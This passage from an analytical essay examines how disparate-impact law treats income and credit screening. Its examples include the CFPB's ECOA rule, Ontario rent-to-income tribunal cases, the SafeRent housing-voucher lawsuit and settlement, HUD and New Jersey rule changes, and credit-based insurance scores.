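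Earlier court decisions do not settle whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau counts two federal appeals courts that found it does, with little discussion, and two that assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds, but it has never ruled on the question. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to the agency, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether they will agree with the Bureau. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., to have the rule set aside. According to the NCLC, the Alliance argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was badly flawed, that the Bureau allowed only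 32 days for comment, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

For automated lending, the shift to intention matters more than the loss of any one example. A model that lowers scores for a trailer-park address has usually learned to do so from past defaults, and no one at the lender may have thought about who lives there. Under the old comment, a resident who could show a racial disparity could make the lender justify using the address, but now she has to show that someone meant it as a stand-in for race. Commenters told the CFPB that disparate impact was especially important for such models because intention is hard to prove. The Bureau replied that liability could burden AI developers and impair the use of AI to expand access to credit, and that the choice belonged to Congress in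 any case. The change also protects pricing by willingness to pay, because a lender that does not have to justify a disparity never has to show that the price reflects creditworthiness.

Discounting benefit income is still banned, because the statute itself lists public assistance and treating income differently because of its source is disparate treatment. But the ban may no longer cover rules that have a similar effect indirectly. For example, a lender that accepts only payslips as proof of income excludes many people who live on benefits, even though its rule doesn't mention benefits. It is unclear whether a court would treat that rule as neutral or as a refusal to count protected income.

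The rule also restricts the only form of compensation ECOA allows, which is special lending programmes for people whom ordinary standards shut out. A for-profit lender could previously design one for people who would probably get no credit, or would get it on worse terms. Now it must show that they would get no credit, and it may not select them by race, color, national origin or sex. Low income is not a protected ground, so a lender can still run a programme for poor borrowers, but only for those it would otherwise refuse. The woman paying 20% for a 5% risk would not qualify, because she can already get a loan.

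Outside ECOA, disparate impact still applies to much of the credit market. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured on one, and *Inclusive Communities* remains binding whatever the housing department does with its own regulation. But the act does not list public assistance, so a mortgage applicant living on benefits would need to show an effect on some other protected group. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants have to rely on state law. The NCLC finds a credit discrimination statute in every state except Mississippi, and names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A bank that operates nationally therefore still has reason to check its minimum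 income for an overdraft line, but whether a woman it turns away has a claim depends on where she lives.

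## Renting: rent-to-income rules and tenants on benefits

Landlords set minimum incomes too, usually as a ratio of rent to income. Many in Ontario reject anyone whose rent would take more than 25 to 35% of their income, according to *Minimum income criteria* by the Ontario Human Rights Commission, the public body that promotes the province's anti-discrimination law, the Human Rights Code. The minimum income varies with the rent, but it is the same for everyone who applies for a given flat. Under a 30% limit, a flat at $800 a month requires a monthly income of at least $2,667.

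Ontario is a useful place to study rent-to-income rules because a tribunal there heard expert evidence on whether they predict unpaid rent. The province's Human Rights Code also bars landlords from discriminating against people who receive public assistance, although it does not list low income itself as a protected ground.

### Kearney v. Bramalea

Three people complained after landlords turned them away. Two of the landlords used rent-to-income ratios, and the third required an income of $22,000 a year, which under a 30% limit would support a rent of $550 a month. In *Kearney v. Bramalea* (1998), a Board of Inquiry, the type of tribunal that then heard complaints under the Code, ruled for all three. The hearings took sixty days over three years, according to *Housing Issues*, by the legal-services firm Riverview Legal Group. The Board awarded damages of $4,000 to $5,000, with interest from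 as early as 1988.

Ontario's Code covers neutral rules that exclude a group identified by a protected ground. The complainant has to show that the landlord uses the rule, that it excludes such a group, and that she belongs to the group. The landlord must then prove that the rule is reasonable and bona fide, meaning adopted in good faith for a real purpose. A tribunal may accept that defence only if meeting the group's needs would cause the landlord undue hardship. The landlord's burden is lighter under the business necessity test in the United States, because the person who sues has to find the less discriminatory alternative.

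The evidence on exclusion came from income statistics. A ratio sets a minimum income for each flat, so a group with lower incomes will fail it more often, and this can be shown without records of actual applicants. The researcher M. Ornstein gave evidence that unattached women were at a disadvantage compared with unattached men. The Board found substantial evidence that income criteria disproportionately exclude groups the Code protects. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Housing* lists lone parents, newcomers, Aboriginal and racialized families, and families in which a parent or child has a disability among those more likely to have a low income.

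Market rents have since extended the effect well beyond those groups. The Advocacy Centre for Tenants Ontario calculated in *Housing Hardship* (2023) that a Toronto renter needed $98,000 a year to afford a one-bedroom flat comfortably. The median renter household had an income of $65,500 in the 2021 census. If "comfortably" means spending 30% of income, that household would have to spend about 45% to rent the same flat, and a landlord with a 30% rule would reject its application. The income figure is older than the rent figure, so the real gap is probably a little smaller.

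A later case, *Vander Schaaf v. M & R Property Management* (2000), partly reproduced in Riverview Legal Group's *Use of Rent/Income Ratios*, shows how poorly this kind of claim is suited to addressing poverty. The Board accepted that rent-to-income ratios disadvantage unattached women, and it counted the complainant as one of them even though she earned a comfortable income. It rejected her age claim because the evidence of disadvantage covered unattached people under 20, and she was older. A single man of 45 in a badly paid job may have no claim, even though the ratio excludes him too.

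### Does the ratio predict unpaid rent?

In *Kearney*, the Board concluded that income criteria are "not a valid predictor of default" (reprinted in Homeless Hub's *Discrimination case study landlord use minimum income criteria*). It also found that the landlords had offered no evidence that their criteria were reasonable. Alabama lost *Dothard* only because it had not proved a connection, whereas the Board said the evidence was against a connection between income criteria and default.

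In its account of the case, the Ontario Human Rights Commission cites studies from 1994 as finding that about a third of Ontarians paid more than 30% of household income in rent, and it adds that the overwhelming majority of them paid in full and on time. This shows that a 30% limit would reject a great many reliable tenants, but not that the ratio has no predictive value. If 2% of tenants below the limit defaulted and 6% of those above it did, the ratio would have real predictive value, even though 94% of the people it excluded would have paid.

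The Commission also cites a 1997 report by its counterpart in Quebec, which found that 78% of defaulting tenants had a job when they failed to pay. Whether this shows that tenants without jobs are no riskier depends on what share of all tenants had jobs. If 100 out of 1,000 tenants defaulted, for example, 78 of those 100 would have jobs and 22 would not.

| Tenants with jobs | Default rate with a job | Default rate without a job |
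|---|---|---|
| 850 of 1,000 | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 11.1% | 7.3% |

The 78% figure is compatible with either conclusion. It also concerns the source of income, not the share spent on rent, and the two differ because many people with jobs have high rent-to-income ratios.

Any study of existing tenants has a further problem, because landlords who use a ratio admit few people above it, and those they do admit probably had something else in their favour, such as a long record of paying on time. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the applicants the landlord refused. In a proper test, a landlord would ignore the ratio for a while, record who pays, and compare tenants with similar rental and credit histories whose rent takes 25%, 35% or 50% of income. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the Board's. The landlords failed to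 show that their cut-offs predicted default, but the published figures do not prove that no cut-off could. The ratio might be a useful predictor at 80% even if it is almost useless between 30% and 40%.

Still, the ratio may work less well for rent than for a loan, because people can put off many other expenses to keep their home. A witness in the hearings recorded in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Tenant Protection Act, 1996* said studies showed that most people on social assistance put rent ahead even of food. Also, someone refused a loan avoids the payments, while someone refused a flat has to rent another one, often at much the same price.

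In 1997, Harcourt Sinclair and Jennifer Newby, two students with part-time jobs at a parcel company, applied for a Toronto flat at $630 a month. According to the Board of Inquiry's decision in *Sinclair and Newby v. Morris A. Hunter Investments Ltd. and Larry McGrath* (2001), the landlord's application letter told applicants that they needed employment income of about three times the rent and a solid work history. The couple did not get the flat. The landlord later blamed an incomplete application and their employer's refusal to confirm that the jobs were permanent, but the property manager's first written reply had said that they needed $24,000. They rented a comparable flat elsewhere for $650, $20 a month more, and testified that they never had trouble paying. One couple's experience proves nothing about default rates in general, but it undercuts the idea that the rule protected them from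 a rent they could not afford.

The property manager wrote that he followed the same guidelines a bank would use for a mortgage. This is a weak justification, because a mortgage lender lends a large sum for decades, while a landlord risks a few months' rent. As with the two overdraft lines, a cut-off that suits a mortgage may be far too strict for a tenancy.

### The landlord's risk

Landlords have a legitimate interest in whether a tenant can pay. The Federation of Rental-housing Providers of Ontario, a landlords' association, argued in *Human Rights and Rental Housing in Ontario* (2007) that a tenancy is a credit transaction, because the landlord hands over the flat and depends on the tenant to keep paying. Ontario law also gives tenants lifetime security of tenure, so the landlord gets only one chance to choose. At the time, a case of non-payment took almost 80 days on average and cost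 the landlord over $3,000.

Those figures help show how well the ratio would have to predict default to be worth using. If applicants above the limit default 2 percentage points more often than applicants below it, accepting one adds an expected cost of $60, or a little over two days' rent on a flat at $800 a month. If the difference is 10 points, the expected cost is $300, which a landlord could reasonably want to avoid. A company with 500 flats can treat either sum as an ordinary expense. A retired couple who let their basement and need the rent for their own mortgage would bear the whole loss from a default, so they have more reason to be cautious.

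Assessing applicants individually also takes longer than applying a cut-off, because someone has to phone former landlords, read credit reports and consider explanations. A landlord whose flat would otherwise stand empty has good reason to make the effort, since losing a month's rent is worse than making a few phone calls. But flats at lower rents rarely stand empty. ACTO's *Tenant Protection and Rent Regulation Report* (2026) puts the vacancy rate for such flats in Toronto at 0.7% in October 2025, compared with 3 to 5% in a healthy market. When another applicant is always waiting, a landlord loses almost nothing by rejecting a reliable one. This may explain why landlords keep using ratios that nobody has shown to be predictive, and it makes competition unlikely to correct the error.

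FRPO wanted the law to reduce the risk directly, by evicting tenants who do not pay more quickly and putting more public money into social assistance and rent banks, which help tenants in arrears. It argued that landlords could afford to accept more low-income tenants if their losses were smaller. That is plausible, but faster eviction would also hurt tenants whose benefit payments arrived late.

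### Ontario's rules on financial information

After the hearings in *Kearney* ended but before the Board ruled, the Ontario government amended the Code to expressly allow landlords to use income information, credit checks, credit references, rental history and guarantees "in the manner prescribed". Its regulation, *O. Reg. 290/98* (1998), sets out the manner.

| What the landlord asks for | What the landlord obtains | What the landlord may use |
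|---|---|---|
| Rental history, credit references or a credit check, but not income | Any of these | Any of these, alone or together |
| Income as well as history and credit information | Both kinds | Income, but only together with everything else obtained |
| Income as well as history and credit information | Income only | Income alone |
| Income only | Income | Nothing, unless the rent itself depends on the tenant's income |

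A landlord may also require a guarantee or a deposit within the limits of tenancy law. The regulation does not authorise landlords to refuse applicants because of a protected ground, including receipt of public assistance.

The rules give rental and credit history priority over income, since a landlord can select tenants on history alone but normally can't select on income without also asking about history. This seems right as a matter of evidence. If an applicant has paid $780 a month for three years on her present income, her record shows she can afford that rent, while a rent-to-income ratio only estimates whether she can. A witness before the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (1997) wanted to go further and stop landlords from considering income at all, leaving them with rental and credit checks. That would have protected people with good records, but a landlord would then know almost nothing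 about a newcomer with no record in Canada who could easily afford the rent.

The regulation controls which facts a landlord combines but does not set how much weight each gets. A landlord could collect all of them and still reject an applicant with three excellent references because her rent would take 31% of her income. A City of Toronto committee had recommended in 1998 that the city ask the province to prohibit minimum income criteria, except in deciding who qualifies for a subsidy. The regulation contains no such prohibition, and people have disagreed ever since about whether rent-to-income ratios remain lawful.

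The tribunals have mostly sided with tenants. In *Vander Schaaf*, the Board stated that permission to obtain income information does not allow a landlord to apply a ratio, though it did not find that the ratio had caused the refusal. In *Sinclair*, the Board held that it could order the landlord to stop using ratios, and it warned all landlords against them. The landlord had not cross-examined the expert witnesses or called any of its own. In *Kearney*, the Board condemned income criteria whether a landlord used them alone or with other criteria. A court that reviewed the decision in 2001 ruled more narrowly, upholding the finding about landlords who had used income criteria as the sole basis for refusal.

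Guidance for housing providers reflects this uncertainty. CHF Canada's summary for housing co-operatives, *Ontario Human Rights Commission policy on human rights and rental housing* (2009), advised co-operatives not to use maximum rent-to-income ratios alone, which implies that they may use the ratios alongside other information. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's own *Policy on human rights and rental housing* is stricter and calls a 30% cut-off illegal except for subsidised units whose rent depends on income. FRPO told the Commission in 2007 that it was satisfied with the regulation as then interpreted, which it described as requiring landlords to consider income together with everything else.

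### Enough income to pay the rent

Under the Commission's policy, a landlord who may not apply a rent-to-income ratio may still look at income, but only to ask whether the applicant has enough to pay the rent, not whether the rest will cover her other expenses. Its *Policy on human rights and rental housing* gives the example of a lone mother who applies for a flat at $800 a month. Her income is $1,627, made up of $904 from social assistance, $323 in child benefit and $400 from a part-time job. Three former landlords recommend her and her credit report is sound, so the landlord rents her the flat.

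The rent takes 49% of her income, so any of the usual ratios would exclude her. Accepting her is still sensible, mainly because of the references. But the Commission's rule is hard to defend if taken literally. A woman with $1,627 a month also has "enough" for a flat at $1,600, and she plainly could not live on the remaining $27. The money left after rent is relevant to whether she will keep paying, just as it was for the borrower left with 1,100 a month after her loan payment. The rule makes more sense as a way to stop landlords from judging how poor people spend their money. Many tenants live on budgets that a landlord would think impossible. ACTO reports that 17.6% of renters in Toronto spend more than half their income on housing. A family's payment record is therefore a better guide than a landlord's guess about what the family needs.

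The Commission holds that landlords may verify that an applicant has a source of income but may not judge its type. *Vander Schaaf*, however, had defined income information as the amount, source and steadiness of income. The two positions are compatible if landlords follow the American rule for lenders, who may ask how long a benefit will last but may not count it for less because it is a benefit.

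England draws a similar line in its Renters' Rights Act 2025. Since May 1, 2026, landlords and letting agents may not stop someone from viewing or renting a home because she claims benefits, and they may not apply a rule in order to make claimants less likely to get the tenancy. They may still consider whether her income would cover the rent, so the protection depends heavily on what counts as affordable. In the Ontario hearings before the 1998 regulation, the witness who spoke about rent and food also told legislators that no one on social assistance could meet a 30% limit at the benefit rates of the time. Where that is true, a landlord who replaces a "no benefits" rule with a 30% rule turns away the same claimants. The English ban on rules applied "in order to" deter claimants covers a landlord who does this deliberately, but it is much less clear that it covers one who simply copied the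 ratio from an industry guide.

Quebec protects poorer people more directly, by making "social condition" a protected ground. The 1997 report by Quebec's human rights commission concluded that choosing tenants by rent-to-income ratio leads to systemic discrimination on that ground against people with low incomes. This argument does not depend on the incomes of women or the young, so it could include the single man of 45 whom Ontario's law leaves out. The report accepted that ability to pay matters, and held that landlords should house people who can show they are able to meet the obligations of a lease, without discriminating by source of income or by ratio. It also held that some risk does not justify refusing people on social assistance as a class. That principle goes beyond task relevance, because it would apply even if recipients did default somewhat more often. The report justified it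 by arguing that housing meets a basic need, which makes a wrongful refusal worse than most other refusals in the market.

### What tenant-screening software would have to do

Software that follows the Ontario rulings would start from the rent for the particular flat and the applicant's total income, counting social assistance in full. An auditor could check this by altering the lone mother's application. Replacing her $904 in assistance with $904 in wages expected to last equally long should not affect the result. The result should change if the rent rises from $800 to $1,700, because her total income would no longer cover it.

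Removing the source-of-income field would not be enough, because software that reads bank transactions can recognise benefits from the payer's name, the deposit date or an amount that matches the official rate. The test with wages and assistance therefore has to change those details as well as the label on the form.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human rights in housing* tells landlords not to view a lack of rental or credit history negatively. Many scoring systems enter a missing record as zero, which treats a refugee who has never rented in Canada like a tenant with a record of failing to pay. Length of employment is also a risky input, because the Board in *Sinclair* found that requiring permanent jobs or a minimum time with an employer discriminates against younger people. Software also should not automatically require a guarantor for applicants with benefit income. The Commission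 reports that many landlords have done this by hand, often applying a strict rent-to-income ratio to the guarantor as well, and few people on assistance know anyone who could meet it.

A company might reply that its data, unlike the evidence in *Kearney*, show that the ratio predicts default. If the comparison held rental and credit history fixed, the company would have a serious answer to the Board's factual finding. The Code would still require the landlord to show that doing without the ratio would cause undue hardship, and an expected loss of $60 per tenancy is hardly that. The Commission's flat prohibition would apply whatever the data showed, which seems too strict if they show that rents above, say, 80% of income very often go unpaid.

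Ranking applicants can shut out people with low incomes even when the software has no cut-off. If thirty people apply for one flat and the program lists them by predicted risk, a slightly lower score for a lower income puts the lone mother behind everyone who earns more, and she never reaches the top of the list. The Commission's policy advises landlords with several applicants to be able to show how they chose, and suggests taking the first person who applied. Software could do the same by checking only whether each applicant can pay the rent, then offering the flat to those who can in the order they applied.

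## Renting: SafeRent scores and housing vouchers

SafeRent Solutions, an American tenant-screening company, sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. In 2022, two renters and a community organisation sued it in Massachusetts (*Louis v. SafeRent*). They complained mainly that the score left out housing vouchers, which pay most of the rent for many low-income tenants.

The federal government funds these vouchers, also called Section 8 vouchers. A local housing agency pays part or all of the rent directly to a private landlord, and the tenant pays any remainder. The agency bases its payment on the tenant's income, local rents and the rent for the particular flat. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case page by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, puts the agency's average share of the rent at over 73%.

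### How the score worked

SafeRent does not disclose its data sources or how it weights each factor, so the public description of the score comes mostly from the lawsuit. According to the plaintiffs' allegations, as summarized in Judge Angel Kelley's (2023) *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, scores ran from 200 to 800, with higher numbers for applicants whom SafeRent expected to be better tenants. The plaintiffs alleged that the inputs were credit history, bankruptcy records, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction history. These covered debts unrelated to renting, which could include an old credit card balance.

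Each landlord chose a minimum score but did not know how SafeRent calculated scores and could not change the formula. The software then returned a decision to accept, decline, or accept with conditions, such as a larger deposit.

The plaintiffs alleged that the credit review did not consider income or assets, and that the score did not include vouchers. If so, an auditor who changed only the applicant's income would have seen no change in the score, and might have concluded that it was free of class bias. Adding a voucher would not have changed the score either, even though a landlord is much more likely to receive the rent when a housing agency pays most of it. An auditor therefore also has to check whether a score leaves out relevant facts.

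### Mary Louis's application

Mary Louis, a Black woman whose voucher covered about 69% of her rent, applied for a flat managed by Metropolitan Management Group in the spring of 2021. Metropolitan told her that its screening service had denied her tenancy because her SafeRent score was too low. In *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, Bedayn (2024) reported for the Associated Press that she had already given notice to her previous landlord and was looking after her granddaughter.

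Louis tried to appeal. Her credit history was not strong, but she sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. Metropolitan replied, "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." She eventually moved into a flat that cost $200 a month more, in a less desirable area.

Monica Douglas, the other renter who sued, had a voucher that covered about 57% of her rent. A different company rejected her because of her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record, but it allowed appeals, and with help from a local housing group she got the flat. This suggests that the score was only part of Louis's problem. Metropolitan had also decided to treat the score as final, so nobody would consider the best evidence about Louis, her sixteen years of paying rent on time, which is a much more direct guide to whether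 she would keep paying than a debt to a credit card company.

### What the voucher changes

A rent-to-income rule shows the effect of leaving out a voucher most clearly, although SafeRent's score was not such a rule. Suppose a flat costs 1,500 a month and the landlord requires an income of three times the rent. A voucher covering 73% of the rent, the alleged average, pays 1,095 and leaves the tenant to pay 405.

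| | Rule applied to the full rent | Rule applied to the tenant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment counted | 1,500 | 405 |
| Income required | 4,500 | 1,215 |
| Payment as a share of an income of 1,300 | 115% | 31% |
| Result for an applicant earning 1,300 | Fails | Passes |

The first calculation uses the full rent, which is more than the applicant's whole income. She will pay only 405 of it and have 895 left. Software that applies the rule to the full rent will reject almost everyone who has a voucher, because vouchers go to people with low incomes.

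The software also needs the amount of each applicant's voucher, since an average can mislead. If the voucher covered 69% of the rent, as Louis's did, the applicant earning $1,300 would pay $465 and need an income of $1,395, so she would narrowly fail. If it covered 57%, as Douglas's did, she would pay $645 and need $1,935. But the housing agency already considers the tenant's income when it sets its payment, so it is unclear how much a second income test adds.

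The voucher matters for a credit-based score too. Suppose the score correctly gives an applicant a 10% chance of missing her payment in some month. The landlord's expected loss that month is 150 without a voucher and 40.50 with one, because only the tenant's 405 is at risk. She could be more than three times as likely to miss a payment as someone without a voucher and still cost the landlord less in unpaid rent. Her risk may also fall because voucher holders who lose a job or suffer certain other hardships can ask for an exemption from the minimum rent. But a voucher does not reduce the cost of an eviction or of repairing damage, and a tenant who lost her voucher would owe the whole rent. These limits justify giving the voucher somewhat less weight than this calculation suggests, but not ignoring it.

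SafeRent's alleged error was therefore that it left out a relevant financial fact, not that it used financial information. A rule against using such information could have made things worse. A voucher shows that someone receives public assistance, so a designer trying to prevent class bias might delete it from the data, which would produce exactly the score that Louis complained about. The lending rules on public assistance suggest that a better approach would be to count the money in full and never mark the applicant down for its source.

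### Does the score predict unpaid rent?

SafeRent marketed its score as a way to identify better renters, and said it weighted each factor by its statistical significance in predicting how a tenancy would go. SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued in its motion to dismiss that credit checks are routine. It cited a handbook from the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which permits owners to reject applicants for poor credit and says that credit checks can help show whether someone is able to pay on time. SafeRent also noted that the two women's vouchers did not cover their whole rent.

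The plaintiffs alleged that the information behind the score has little or no relationship to the risk of unpaid rent. In Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center said there was no evidence that credit scores predict tenants' ability to pay rent.

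The case settled before any court tested these claims. SafeRent was right that a tenant who owes 405 may fail to pay it, and that a history of unpaid bills could be a warning. But the score should then predict whether the tenant will pay the 405, and a score based on tenants who owe the full rent might do that badly. Being allowed to check credit also doesn't settle whether a landlord may ignore the voucher when doing so. Kavanagh's claim, if correct, would show only that nobody had established a connection, and there could still be one.

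Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are less precise for people with low incomes. Voucher holders all have low incomes, so this gives some independent reason to doubt their SafeRent scores. But Blattner and Nelson studied loans, and people who fall behind on a credit card may still pay their rent first. A direct test would compare voucher holders with similar rental histories to see whether those with lower scores more often fail to pay their own share of the rent. SafeRent is much better placed to run this test than any applicant because it knows what goes into the score.

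### The 2023 ruling

On January 9, 2023, the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of the law in a case between other parties. The Department of Justice (2023) addressed how much a plaintiff must allege to bring a disparate-impact claim and argued that the Fair Housing Act applies to screening companies. In describing the allegations, it called voucher use a highly relevant factor that the score did not account for.

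Judge Kelley ruled on July 26, 2023, that the housing discrimination claims could go ahead. At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so she made no finding that SafeRent had discriminated.

SafeRent argued that landlords make the housing decisions and that it only supplies information. Kelley replied that the act forbids making housing unavailable on a protected ground and does not limit liability to whoever makes the final decision. According to the plaintiffs, SafeRent effectively controlled the outcome, because it alone determined how to calculate the scores and Metropolitan told Louis that Metropolitan could not override them.

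That argument can fail once a court hears evidence. Six days earlier, Bryant (2023), in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, had ruled for the same company, under its former name, on Fair Housing Act claims about a different screening product. After a trial, she found the plaintiffs had not proved that the company made housing unavailable. Kelley distinguished that case because its facts differed and the parties had already exchanged evidence.

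The plaintiffs alleged that in October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. SafeRent and Metropolitan objected that these figures described the general population and did not show whom landlords had rejected. Alabama had made a similar objection in *Dothard*. Kelley held that, for now, the plaintiffs could rely on the reasonable inference that if low credit scores make rejection more likely, groups that tend to have lower scores will probably be rejected more often. She also declined to penalise the plaintiffs for not knowing the weight of each factor, since SafeRent had kept the weights secret.

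The hardest question was causation. The 2015 ruling in *Inclusive Communities* allows disparate-impact claims in housing, but a plaintiff has to identify a policy that causes the disparity, and a defendant is not liable for racial disparities it did not create. SafeRent did not create the differences in wealth and credit, but Kelley found it enough that the defendants "decided to rely on those inequities" and that their reliance allegedly led to more rejections.

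Her reasoning resembles Hellman's objection to compounding injustice, and taken alone it would also rule out almost any financial screening. The legal test avoids this result because it lets a landlord or screening company justify its policy. SafeRent could have tried to show that credit history predicts unpaid rent, but it would then have had to explain why it left out the voucher.

Kelley dismissed the plaintiffs' separate claims under a Massachusetts consumer protection law. The law generally treats conduct as unfair only if it is egregious, and the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct that bad.

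### The settlement

On November 20, 2024, Kelley approved a $2.275 million settlement that bars SafeRent from putting its score in certain screening reports, including those on applicants who use housing vouchers. The change protects voucher holders in Massachusetts. According to Greater Boston Legal Services, if SafeRent wants to use another screening score after five years, an independent organisation that the plaintiffs accept must first validate it. SafeRent admitted no fault and said it still believed its scores were lawful, but that litigation was expensive and time-consuming.

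Removing the score is a cruder remedy than adding the voucher to it. The plaintiffs' lawyers say landlords will have to evaluate voucher holders on their full record. That should help someone like Louis if a leasing agent reads her references, but an agent could also reject her for the same old debts. A score that included both the voucher and her rent payments might treat her better and more consistently. Such a score would still be allowed with outside validation, which could finally produce evidence about whether these scores work.

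### Source-of-income laws

The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, but not source of income. Although the federal government pays for vouchers, protection against discrimination for using one generally depends on state and local law. Massachusetts has a source-of-income law, so the plaintiffs could bring two kinds of claim, one for rejected Black and Hispanic voucher holders and one for all rejected voucher holders, including white applicants.

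A source-of-income law clearly applies when a landlord advertises that he will not accept vouchers. It is harder to apply when he accepts them in principle but uses the same income or credit rule for everyone. If he requires income of three times the full $1,500 rent, every applicant must earn $4,500, so he can say that he treats them all alike. But a tenant with a voucher will pay only $405 of that rent, so she must earn about eleven times what she will pay.

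The Massachusetts claim could address this problem because it covered disparate impact as well as open refusal. In a similar Washington, D.C., case, a property company rejected a voucher holder over her income and credit and argued that its requirements applied uniformly, according to Midpage's summary of *Doe v. Bozzuto Management Company*. The court allowed her source-of-income claim to proceed. Like Kelley's ruling, that decision came before any trial, so it does not establish when a uniform rule is unlawful.

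Even a strong source-of-income law does little for poor people who receive no assistance, because it covers where income comes from, not how much a person has. A warehouse worker who earns 4,000 a month and fails the 4,500 test has no unusual source of income to protect, even though the rent would take 37.5% of his pay, a smaller share than many tenants spend.

### HUD's proposal to withdraw its regulation

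*Inclusive Communities* remains binding, but HUD is moving to withdraw its regulation on how disparate-impact claims work in housing. HUD adopted the regulation in 2013, with a three-step test of disparity, justification and less discriminatory alternative. In 2020 it issued a version that would have made claims harder to bring, but a court blocked that version before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 approach in 2023.

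On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the regulation and leave the subject to the courts. It relied on the president's 2025 order against disparate-impact liability, and argued that the regulation no longer carried special weight in court after *Loper Bright* and did not keep up with new decisions. The proposal was still not final on August 10, 2026, when HUD (2026) published a supplemental notice and proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes as well. The notice opened another 60 days for comments.

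HUD says that withdrawing the housing regulation would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. This is roughly true of the law courts apply. Kelley took the elements of the claim in *Louis* from earlier court decisions, including *Miller v. Countrywide Bank*, and another judge could do the same without the regulation. The practical effect may be larger. In *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, Lehman (2026) expects courts to vary more, which would make cases slower and more expensive. Lawyers might then be less willing to represent renters who cannot pay them.

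Renters are also less likely to get help from HUD. *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, from the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group, reports that a HUD memorandum gives claims of intentional discrimination priority over disparate-impact claims. That makes private lawsuits and state enforcement more important. According to NFHA (2026), the fair-housing alliance suing over the new credit rule, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections.

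### New Jersey's rules

New Jersey went in the opposite direction from HUD, publishing detailed disparate impact regulations on December 15, 2025. The regulations implement the state's Law Against Discrimination and apply to housing, lending and employment, among other areas. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Disparate Impact Discrimination Rule Notice of Proposal* (2024) described the proposed rules as codifying the standard that courts and the Division already used.

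New Jersey's disparate impact rules cover landlords' minimum income requirements, other financial standards and use of credit history. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says automatic denials based on credit scores or income cut-offs are legally risky under the rules when they disproportionately exclude protected groups. The state prefers individual assessment. Law360 reported that the state's announcement gave the example of a landlord who automatically rejects people with low credit scores. That policy could be unlawful if the landlord could use a less discriminatory method, such as checking whether applicants have a steady job or enough income to pay the rent.

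That alternative would help a tenant with poor credit and good wages. It would help a voucher holder only if the landlord compared her income with her share of the rent. If he compared it with the full rent, the applicant earning 1,300 would avoid rejection over her credit score but fail the income test.

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights also removed the words "equally effective" from its test for an acceptable alternative in the final version of its *DCR Disparate Impact Discrimination Rules* (2025), explaining that the state's courts had never required alternatives to be equally effective. Suppose a credit cut-off reduces unpaid rent slightly more than checking references does, but excludes many more Black applicants. Under an "equally effective" standard, the landlord could keep the cut-off. Without those words, a court has more freedom to decide that references serve the landlord's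 purpose well enough. The landlord may then have to give up a little accuracy to reduce the disparity, which goes beyond pure task relevance. How much accuracy is unclear, and the courts will probably have to decide case by case.

The rules discuss automated tools mainly in employment. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) defines an automated employment decision tool broadly enough to include software that only assists a human decision. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a company that uses someone else's tool may be liable for an unlawful disparate impact even if it took reasonable steps to prevent one. If New Jersey applies the same principle to housing, a landlord in Metropolitan's position could not avoid liability by saying that a screening company produced the score. Landlords would then have a strong reason to ask whether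 a score takes account of vouchers before buying it.

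## Insurance: credit history as a price factor

SafeRent used credit records to predict whether people would be good tenants. American car and home insurers use the same records to predict the cost of a customer's claims. They turn the record into a credit-based insurance score and usually charge people with low scores more. The score does predict claims, but an unpaid credit card bill does not cause a crash or a kitchen fire, which makes this the hardest case for the task-relevance baseline.

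### How an insurance score differs from a lending score

The fullest official account of these scores is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). The usual inputs are late payments, bankruptcies, how close customers are to their credit limits, recent credit applications, length of credit history and types of credit used. Lenders' scores use much the same information, but they predict repayment, while insurance scores predict the number or cost of claims.

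To build a credit-based insurance score, a developer takes a sample of past policies with known losses, looks up each customer's credit record as it stood when the policy began, and fits a model that predicts the losses from the records. The model usually predicts the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. Suppose customers with two late payments cost an insurer 75 in claims for every 100 they pay in premiums, and everyone else costs 60. The premiums already reflect age and driving record, so the difference suggests that late payments help predict claims even after accounting for those factors.

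Insurers use the score to predict claims, not whether a customer will pay her premiums. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, argues that home insurers have no good reason to look at credit because they can cancel the policy of anyone who doesn't pay. This common objection addresses only the risk of unpaid premiums.

### The 2007 study of car insurance

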